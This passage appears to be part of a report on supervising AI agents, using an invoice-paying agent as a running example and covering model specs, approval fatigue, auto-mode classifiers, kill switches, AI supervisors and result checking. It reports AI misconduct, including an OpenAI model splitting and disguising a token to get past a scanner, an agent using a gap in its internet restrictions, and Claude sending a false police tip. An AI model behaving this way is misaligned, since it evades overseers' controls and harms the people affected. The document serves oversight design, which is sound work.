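Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration said AI companies must now notify affected parties of such incidents. Many of the cases come from tests, which may put models in stranger situations than an accounts department would,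 but at least one occurred while a researcher was using Claude for ordinary work. In the police case, nobody at Anthropic noticed for ten weeks.

### What developers now ask of their models

Both OpenAI and Microsoft have recently written down what a model should do when its instructions don't cover a situation or a restriction blocks its work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of 29 October 2026, announces a version built around five values, with "faithfulness to human intent" as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

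Faithfulness in this sense differs from literal obedience. OpenAI thinks a model that follows only the wording will fail in cases nobody foresaw. But it also objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026), because such a model replaces the person's judgment with its own. The model should instead state its assumptions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use a preference for predictable hours that the person mentioned earlier, as long as it states the assumption and lets the person correct it.

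The Spec's examples about agents are stricter. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports several:

- A user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. The model must still stop if the bank details change from one month to the next.
- Before booking a business trip, the model proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a period of 24 hours in which to complete the bookings. It must then keep to both, even if going beyond them would benefit the user.
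- A user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit failure and ask whether the user will pay.

An agent that behaved like this would probably have questioned "Clear the backlog" before paying 210 doubtful invoices. The manager would still have needed a mandate, because an agent can infer that a company does not want to overpay, but not that this company would rather pay the undisputed part of an invoice than hold all of it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases. The bank-details example is a fair illustration, because almost any accounts department would give the same answer.

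Mowshowitz also reports two changes concerning side effects. Models must now treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. A model that followed this rule would have been less likely to send the Philadelphia tip. But OpenAI now lets users override the general principle of controlling side effects, so a supervisor who cares about them should put the limits in the mandate rather than rely on the default.

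Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, from September 2026, puts more weight on rules. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model must fail a task if it cannot complete it without breaking the code. The Indian Express adds that any violation counts as a failure, whatever the model achieved by it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) gives the order of precedence as the code, then the policies of the organisation that operates the model, then the user's instructions. Models must also stay within their authorised scope.

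Microsoft's rule deals with obstacles more directly than OpenAI's principle, because the model does not have to work out whether the person would mind. But the rule gives less help with unstated assumptions. The manager's first draft had no rule against paying a doubtful invoice, so a model that was careful only about rules could have paid it. A supervisor would want an agent that is careful about rules and also considers what the person would mind.

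Neither can be relied on yet. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its code and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents bypass explicit refusals, exceed their permissions or misrepresent the obstacles that stopped them. In one study, models that scored better on such a test also tended to behave better in real use, but some respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The tests can therefore help a company choose between models, but they are less useful for predicting how often an agent will overstep.

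Supervisors can make it easier for an agent to stop. Under the last trigger for individual cases in the invoice mandate, unfinished work counts as a correct result if the agent reports it honestly. The company then has to treat it as one. If the manager reruns every unfinished job with the instruction to try harder, the agent will go back to treating the limit as an obstacle.

### Where revision runs out

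O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* objects that nobody can write reasonable rules for every situation. If anyone could, making and enforcing laws would be much easier. The article also points out that long instructions are likely to contain conflicts. A manager who adds a rule after every bad month will therefore create some new problems while solving old ones. A good revision often takes something out, as the second revision did at the wholesale company.

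Baum and colleagues accept that no mandate can be complete. They doubt that even unlimited time would make one complete, since the same action can be right in one case and wrong in another. They ask only that people write down what they can state now, in a form they can revise.

This reply works well for most of what the invoice agent does. The gap in the first draft cost £9,450, most of which the company can recover from suppliers it deals with every month. The second lost the company some goodwill. These losses are tolerable in exchange for learning what the mandate should have contained. But revisions must reach the agent promptly. If the manager corrects the text on the 3rd and the software doesn't load it until the 1st of the following month, the agent can repeat the same mistake in the meantime.

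The reply fails for irreversible actions, such as disclosing a confidential manuscript, because the revision comes too late. The agent can flag such actions for review, but if the manager has to foresee each harm to know which actions the agent should flag, the problem of completeness remains.

A partial solution is to follow the example of the chemical plants and have the mandate forbid any irreversible action it does not expressly allow. The manager then has to know which actions are irreversible, but not every way they might go wrong. This is easier, though it can still be difficult. Submitting a web form, for example, can look like a small step even when the form belongs to a homicide unit. Strictly speaking, every letter to a supplier is irreversible too, and if a clerk had to approve them all, the company would lose much of the benefit of the agent. As a compromise, the invoice mandate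 allows letters about invoices to addresses on file, where the worst likely result is embarrassment, and requires approval for any others.

Payments call for less compromise. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a legal briefing, says that people who give their bank credentials to someone else, human or AI, are responsible to the bank for what follows, unless they had told the bank they were withdrawing the authority or the bank broke its own security procedures. If the agent held the credentials and paid a fraudster, the wholesale company probably could not expect its bank to bear the loss. Under the mandate, the agent only schedules payments, and a person has to release them. This protects the company only if that person looks at the schedule before signing.

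## Supervising while the work runs

Once the agent starts work, its supervisor can approve each action before it happens, approve a plan and let the agent carry it out, watch the run and interrupt it if necessary, or wait for the agent to ask for input. Most supervisors need more than one of these methods, because each misses errors that another would catch.

### What each way of supervising can catch

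Approving each action catches errors that are visible in the request. If the invoice agent proposes to pay into an account that isn't on file, a clerk can refuse the request before any money moves. But a request to pay for 500 boxes looks correct unless it also shows that the warehouse counted 480. The clerk also can't see patterns across many actions, or a forbidden result that the agent reaches in small steps. OpenAI describes a model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token, the model split the token in two and disguised the pieces.

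Plan approval lets people catch misunderstandings before the agent acts on them. If the plan is to hold every mismatched invoice until the supplier replies, the accounts manager can object that small suppliers would wait weeks for payment. But the manager cannot catch a wrong payment amount at this stage, because the agent has not yet worked out the amounts. The agent may also depart from the plan later.

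A person who watches an agent work can catch problems that nobody expected, such as the agent sending the same supplier 40 emails in an hour. This works only if the person can recognize the error and the agent is slow enough to follow. Few of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tried to watch agents as they worked.

Supervisors spend the least time when they wait for the agent to ask them. This works when the agent recognises that it is unsure, or when it reaches a situation that its mandate tells it to escalate, but not when it is confidently wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police without asking anyone first.

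Under the wholesale company's mandate, the agent already has to get approval for unusual payments and refer doubtful cases. The manager could also approve a short plan before the agent changes how it matches invoices, since each change affects thousands of payments.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 to show how people choose among these methods as they get used to an agent. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in records from Claude Code. Traffic from other companies' software covered more kinds of work, but it consisted of 998,481 separate actions that Anthropic could not join into complete runs. Claude classified the data from both sources.

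Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and also to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval before acting (11%). When people interrupted, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of the time it was because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons overlap little with Claude's, which suggests that waiting for Claude to ask is a poor substitute for watching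 it work. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one when the request appears, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they stop approving each action, they have to interrupt to stop a bad one, so the rising rate suggests that experienced people are still paying attention and have learned when to step in. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some support for this view. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

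The other interpretation is habituation, in which people tire of approval requests, switch them off and look less closely at what the agent does. The rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. New users may approve each action only because Claude Code required it by default at the time. The study also counted interruptions without measuring whether they came when they were needed, so a person who interrupts often may still miss an action that matters.

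### Approval fatigue

Later evidence favours habituation, at least for individual commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were then accepting 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. It also reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, so they received fewer requests.

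Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove inattention. A better test is whether people refuse the harmful ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

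Approval fatigue would explain why the share of testers who didn't approve the dangerous command fell from 17% to 5%. But about 83% approved it even early on, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they missed it. Some may not have recognised the danger. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and people guarding their own projects might do better. Anthropic used the result to support a change to its own product, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

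If real approvers perform about this badly, many approval steps are not worth their cost. At the wholesale company's Irish branch, a €1 check on an ordinary invoice pays for itself only if it catches at least 20% of errors. A check that catches 13.6% would prevent an average loss of €0.68.

People seem to read some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan gives people more to disagree about, so the gap partly reflects taste. Still, both interpretations of the autonomy study could be right, each about a different kind of request. People may think about plans, which come up occasionally and concern something they understand, but approve frequent commands without much thought.

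A supervisor should receive few requests, each with the facts needed to judge it. A clerk might carefully read 20 requests a month to change suppliers' bank details, especially if each request shows the old and new account numbers side by side and the supplier's phone number.

Anthropic's solution was to have another AI do most of the approving. In "auto mode", a separate program judges each potentially harmful action before it runs. The program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed the testers, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

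The program does worse when the danger is less obvious. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the program let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A careful person would probably have refused. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

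### How many agents one person can supervise

When agents need less attention, one person can supervise several. Researchers in robotics estimate how many with a formula called fan-out:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Fan-out (FO) is the number of robots, or agents, that one person can handle. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can be left alone, and interaction time (IT) is how long it then needs attention. If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, FO = NT/IT + 1 = 20/5 + 1 = 5. While the first agent works alone, the supervisor can spend five minutes on each of the other four and return to the first just as it needs help.

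This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the agents need help one at a time and that the supervisor never takes a break. In practice, two agents will sometimes need help at once, and one will have to wait. Suppose the 20 minutes of work and five minutes of help are averages, and the actual times vary randomly with an exponential distribution, as queueing models usually assume. With five agents, each request then waits about six minutes on average before the supervisor gets to it, so an agent works for 20 minutes in every 31 instead of 20 in every 25.

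Losing context further reduces the number of agents one person can supervise. A supervisor who returns to an agent after 20 minutes has to work out what it was doing and why. If this takes three minutes, each visit lasts eight minutes instead of five, and FO falls to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5, which in practice means three agents. A request would still wait more than five minutes on average with three agents, compared with about two minutes with two agents.

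An agent that has stopped to ask a question loses only time while it waits for its supervisor, but one that has gone wrong without detecting the error keeps making mistakes. The formula can therefore be badly misleading if a manager measures neglect time (NT) by the gaps between an agent's questions. An agent that never asks for help would seem to have a very long NT, so the manager would give each supervisor more of the agents that most need watching. NT should instead be the time during which any mistakes the agent makes are likely to remain tolerable.

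A supervisor also can't take NT from published scores such as METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. As Zhu and Cai point out, such a figure measures how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can safely run unattended, and it is based on a 50% success rate. Completing half of all 12-hour tasks does not make an agent safe to leave alone with the company's money for 12 hours. The accounts manager would learn more by supervising one agent closely for a week and noting how long it usually goes before making a mistake that matters.

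### What a real power to stop requires

Someone who notices a problem must also be able to stop the agent. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. The button is useful only if the person at it has the authority to press it and the stop takes effect before the harm spreads. The work also needs a safe state to return to, and the harmful action must still be reversible or incomplete.

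In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff may have taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that the run was allowed to continue.

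On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping its research jobs. OpenAI promises that the system will halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (*Control Room*). Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job must send an identification code whenever it requests output from a model. The software running the model then checks in Control Room whether the job may continue, and rejects the request if someone has ended the job. The 35-second delay comes from temporary storage that helps the system handle the volume of requests. Because the check takes place where the model runs, it works even if the job's own code is faulty. If Control Room itself fails, the software rejects every request.

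The design is good because an agent or a careless programmer cannot easily get around the stop. It also partly solves the problem of authority, since OpenAI's monitoring system can order a stop itself in serious cases. But as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. In September, a faster switch would have made little difference while staff were still unsure whether to use it. A rule such as "if in doubt, stop the run and review it afterwards" might have saved more time. OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system or how many of the alerts that led to stops were false.

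A delay of 35 seconds is probably short enough for most research runs, but an invoice agent that acted every two seconds could take another 17 actions in that time. If those actions only add payments to a schedule, a clerk can remove them before anyone releases the money.

An agent that stops halfway can also leave problems behind. Control Room cuts off the model's output, but CIOL notes that the rest of the job may keep running. OpenAI can usually abandon a research job and lose little more than computing time. But if the invoice agent stopped between promising to pay a supplier and scheduling the payment, the supplier would expect money that never came. The company needs a record of each completed step and a rule for unfinished cases, such as returning each of those invoices to a clerk as unpaid.

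Stopping an agent can't undo an irreversible action. In its study of agents' actions, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That is one action in 125, and an agent may take several hundred on a long job. A company can require approval before such actions or delay their effects. If its mail system holds the agent's messages for an hour before sending them, the supervisor has that hour to intervene.

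### AI models as live supervisors

AI already does much of the monitoring at Anthropic, which runs too many agents for people to follow. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well AI models can supervise a run as it happens. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where AI agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. In one type of task, the agent had to work out what a customer was owed for late deliveries. It had to find the current policy among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds and ignore a false claim in the customer's message.

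A second model supervised each run. Before any irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the agent proceed or, at most once per run, substitute an action of its own. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, but the supervisor did not know which.

To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment just before it. They then let the original agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own action. The difference between the two success rates measured how much the supervisor had helped, without giving credit for recoveries the agent would have made anyway.

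All five supervisors raised the success rate on runs heading for failure, by between 31 and 46 percentage points. The two best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were too close to rank, and they also did the most reasoning before each decision. Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so when one failed to save a run, it had usually chosen the wrong moment or the wrong correction rather than failed to intervene.

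Canale and Soulis also showed four of these models the complete failed runs and asked each for the one change that would have made the run succeed. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did well at this, with an improvement of 45 points, but was the weakest live supervisor, at 31. During live runs it tended to step in early and have the agent read another document or order, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models showed no clear gap between the two tasks. Still, a company choosing an AI supervisor should test it on live runs, because a model that explains past failures well may supervise poorly.

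The test covered only small models making honest mistakes, so it does not show how these supervisors would handle a stronger agent or one that hid what it was doing. It also didn't compare the supervisors with people. The models may share blind spots too. When Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the 62 failed runs to diagnose, there were five that none of the models could repair, so adding more AI supervisors might not help with cases like those.

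False alarms would be a bigger problem in an ordinary office than they were in the test. Each supervisor intervened in one to eight of the 25 runs that were going to succeed, but this did little harm because the agent usually completed the task anyway. Most of the test runs were failing, however, whereas perhaps one in 100 of the wholesale company's invoices goes wrong. DeepSeek's model intervened in three of those 25 runs, or 12%. At that rate, it would flag about 475 of the month's 3,960 correct invoices, along with whichever of the 40 wrong ones it caught. If clerks had to review every flag, they would develop approval fatigue again.

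A second, more careful check can remove most false alarms, but it can also let more overreaching actions through. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, a quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding a slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%. It also raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

This evidence supports having AI do the continuous monitoring, which people do badly, while a person handles the few cases it refers and remains responsible for irreversible decisions. The wholesale company could let an AI supervisor hold any payment but not release one. A mistaken hold takes a clerk a few minutes to deal with and may make a supplier wait an extra day, but the company might never recover money paid on a false invoice.

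## Checking results when the method is unknown

Some errors will get past anyone who supervises the run, whether a person or another AI, so someone has to judge the finished work without knowing how the agent produced it. How well they can do this depends mostly on what they can compare the work with. A clerk who knows nothing about the agent can still tell that an invoice for 500 is wrong by recounting the boxes in the warehouse. If the clerk has only the agent's payment schedule and its reasons, they can tell little more than whether the schedule looks normal.

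The fact that finished work looks normal is poor evidence that it has no silent defects, which are errors that no visible failure or routine check reveals. Two research groups have recently tested how well people find errors in work that an agent presents as complete.

### Silent defects in code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent whose output the researchers had arranged. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in the other two, with a comment that explained the problem. Participants had to get each piece of code through ready-made checks before handing it in. The researchers told them at the start that these checks covered only basic functions.

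Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues do not report a detection rate for the visible failures, but participants could hardly miss them, because nobody could submit code until it passed the checks.

People who missed a silent defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants the results for their first three solutions. The success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, but confidence hardly changed. It was nearly as high after a miss as after a success.

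Most participants tried to check the work, and they relied on the ready-made checks alone in only six of the 71 cases. In 23 cases they added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five they tested for a real risk, but not the actual defect. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They fixed it in 26 of these, failed to recognise what the evidence meant in five, and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four. In the remaining two cases, they fixed the defect by reading and editing the code directly.

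A generic check can be useless, as one task shows. The program had to total each member's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds as well. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, and testing a cancelled charge would not, because the program handled those correctly. Testing a £50 charge followed by a £50 refund would expose it, because the program would return £50 instead of zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask how the program might mishandle a refund.

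Participants fixed the defect in this task 75% of the time, the highest rate for any task. The lowest rate was 8%, on a task where the agent treated back-to-back classes as overlapping. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

People who knew the programming language better fixed more of the silent defects, with beginners fixing 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. People spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), and spent more of that time not typing. When the same person found one defect and missed another, they usually rated their checking as more thorough on the one they found. A manager deciding whether to trust a check will probably learn more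 by asking what the checker tested than by asking how sure they are.

A visible failure may make people check more carefully, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the difference could easily be smaller than it looks. The tasks were also short and nothing depended on them, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been high.

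### Reading the agent's log

Many agents show a log of their steps, which a supervisor could read to look for errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and displays its plan, each action and a series of screenshots.

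In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could correct it as it worked. The results were wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several checked only the final result.

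For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a paragraph linked to screenshots. The third, a "specification", listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked paragraph and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough.

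People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can make a mistake in any step of a sensible plan. For example, an invoice agent may plan to compare the invoice with the order and the warehouse record, but check them against the wrong delivery.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that linked the specification to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

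| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but accuracy rose by only two answers out of 48. The reported averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. With 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain, including the rise in confidence.

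The new display may have raised confidence because it used green ticks to mark the requirements that the agent reported meeting. The researchers added these ticks by hand based on the agent's account, so requirements that the agent wrongly reported meeting also got ticks. A better layout helps people find information in the log, but it doesn't show whether that information is correct.

### Seven kinds of check

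The table lists several kinds of check a supervisor can use, roughly from weakest to strongest. The order is rough because a careful test can be stronger than a careless sample.

| Check | What a good outcome establishes | A wrong payment it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A look at whether the result is plausible | The result resembles correct work | The company pays for 500 boxes when 480 arrived |
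| The agent's own account | The agent reports having done the work properly | The agent reports checking the warehouse record but never opened it |
| Tests the agent wrote | The work passes in the cases the agent included | The agent misread the refund rule, and its test repeats the misreading |
| Independent tests | The work passes in the cases somebody else included | Nobody included a delivery that the supplier had split in two |
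| A random sample redone by hand | The error rate is probably below a certain level | None of the month's four false invoices is in the sample |
| A second system | Two systems reached the same result | Both systems relied on the same false supplier record |
| Formal proof | The result follows from the rules as written | The written rules leave out refunds |

Plausibility used to be better evidence than it is now. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly, but that "AI has broken that signal." In an accounts department, an AI agent that has misunderstood an invoice will probably still write a clear note about it, whereas a clerk's note tends to show the confusion. A quick look is still worthwhile because it takes little time and catches obvious errors, such as a £48,000 payment for a box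 of pens.

An agent usually bases its work and its tests on the same reading of the task, so a misreading can affect both. An agent that treats refunds as cancellations might write a test in which a member pays £50, gets £50 back and still has a total of £50. Its program would pass. A supervisor can catch some misreadings by checking the results that the tests expect. In this example, an accountant who has never seen the programming language can tell that the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's tests are useful if the person understands what they cover and what they leave out.

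Independent tests come from someone who works from the requirements rather than the finished work. For each requirement, that person looks for a case that would come out differently if the agent had got the requirement wrong. One participant in the coding experiment noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried a mix, and exposed the defect. The accounts manager could similarly invent a dozen invoices, including a split delivery, a credit note and a duplicate with a new invoice number, and run them with payments switched off. The agent shouldn't see the expected answers, since it might then produce them without doing the work.

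### How much a sample can show

Unlike tests, a random sample lets the manager estimate how many errors remain. For example, a clerk might draw 300 of the month's 4,000 invoices at random, work out each payment from the original documents, and find that all 300 match the agent's figures. Some of the other 3,700 may still be wrong.

If the agent's error rate is p, the chance that 300 invoices contain no errors is about (1 − p)^300. At an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the sample size is a shortcut to this bound, and here it gives 3/300 = 1%. At that rate, up to about 40 of the 4,000 payments may still be wrong.

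The manager learns much less from a smaller sample. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of containing any errors. In more than a third of months with that error rate, the manager would see a perfect sample while about 40 payments were wrong. After a clean sample of 100, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%, or 120 payments.

If the clerk finds one error in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or 63 payments. The manager should also find out what caused the error. A misread digit may be an isolated slip, but if the agent paid twice for a split delivery, it has probably done so for others, and the clerk can look for those directly.

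These figures all assume that the clerk catches every error in the sample. If the clerk catches only 60%, a clean sample of 300 gives a bound of 3/(300 × 0.6) = 1.7%, or 67 payments. If the clerk caught only 39%, as the participants did with silent defects, the bound would be about 100 payments. This is a good reason to have the clerk work out each payment before seeing the agent's answer, although it takes longer. At five minutes an invoice, a sample of 300 takes 25 hours.

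The company can spread this work out. Three error-free samples of 100 invoices, one a month, support the same 1% bound on the average error rate over the three months, as long as the agent works the same way throughout. If the company installs a new model or rewrites the mandate, the manager has to start counting again. The sample must also be random. The first 300 invoices of the month may leave out suppliers who bill late in the month, and a sample picked by the agent would establish very little.

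Even a good random sample is a poor way to check large or unusual payments. Suppose 20 of the 4,000 payments are for more than £50,000. A random sample of 300 would include one or two of them on average, and about one sample in five would include none. The manager should have someone check all 20. Rare frauds are also easy to miss. If four of the month's invoices are false, a sample of 300 has only a 27% chance of including any of them. This is another reason for a person to check every payment to a new supplier or a changed bank account, as the company's mandate already requires.

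Groups that are too big to check completely need samples of their own. About 75 of the 300 sampled invoices would come from the wholesale company's small suppliers, who send 1,000 invoices a month. Finding no errors in those 75 gives an upper bound of 4% on the group's error rate, so all 40 of the possible wrong payments could be to small suppliers. To get a 1% bound for this group, the clerk would have to redo about 300 of its invoices. Auditors sometimes sample pounds instead of invoices, which makes a £50,000 payment 100 times as likely to be picked as a £500 one. This is a good way to find expensive errors, but it would find fewer of the errors that hurt small suppliers.

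### A second system

A second system can check all 4,000 invoices, but how much this helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose each system gets 40 invoices wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 80 invoices, which a clerk can settle, and on average both will be wrong on fewer than one. If they share half their errors and give the same wrong answer each time, they will disagree on only 40 invoices, and 20 wrong payments will go through. The manager might take the smaller number of disagreements as a good sign, even though it results from shared errors that the check missed.

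A second copy of the same model is therefore a weak check. Different models are better, but Canale and Soulis found that even they can share blind spots. It may be better to compare the agent with a system that works quite differently, such as ordinary software that matches order numbers and quantities. To estimate how many errors the two systems share, the clerk can draw the random sample from the invoices on which they agree.

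### Formal proof

Formal proof is the strongest check of a result whose method nobody understands. A person or AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, which is exact enough for a computer to check every step. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

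In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how long waves can stay sharply focused. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, the models produced the final proof on 18 October, a version in Lean followed the next day, and OpenAI published both. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* says the result also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, in all dimensions. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem without being able to follow any of the proof or knowing how the models found it.

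Lean can check a proof that is too long for anyone to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude and announced in November is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean had run it through the checker and had "full confidence" in it, Hindustan Times reports. Human referees have struggled with much shorter proofs. When Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, the referees spent years on the proof and still could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

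The guarantee covers only the statement that the computer checked. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. People can fall behind with this. On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, 42% with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. But confirming the match is far less work than checking the proofs. For one release of ten results, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, there were twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The reader has to know exactly what the problem means but doesn't have to understand the method.

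A formal proof also doesn't certify the explanation that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean, but ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted this proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

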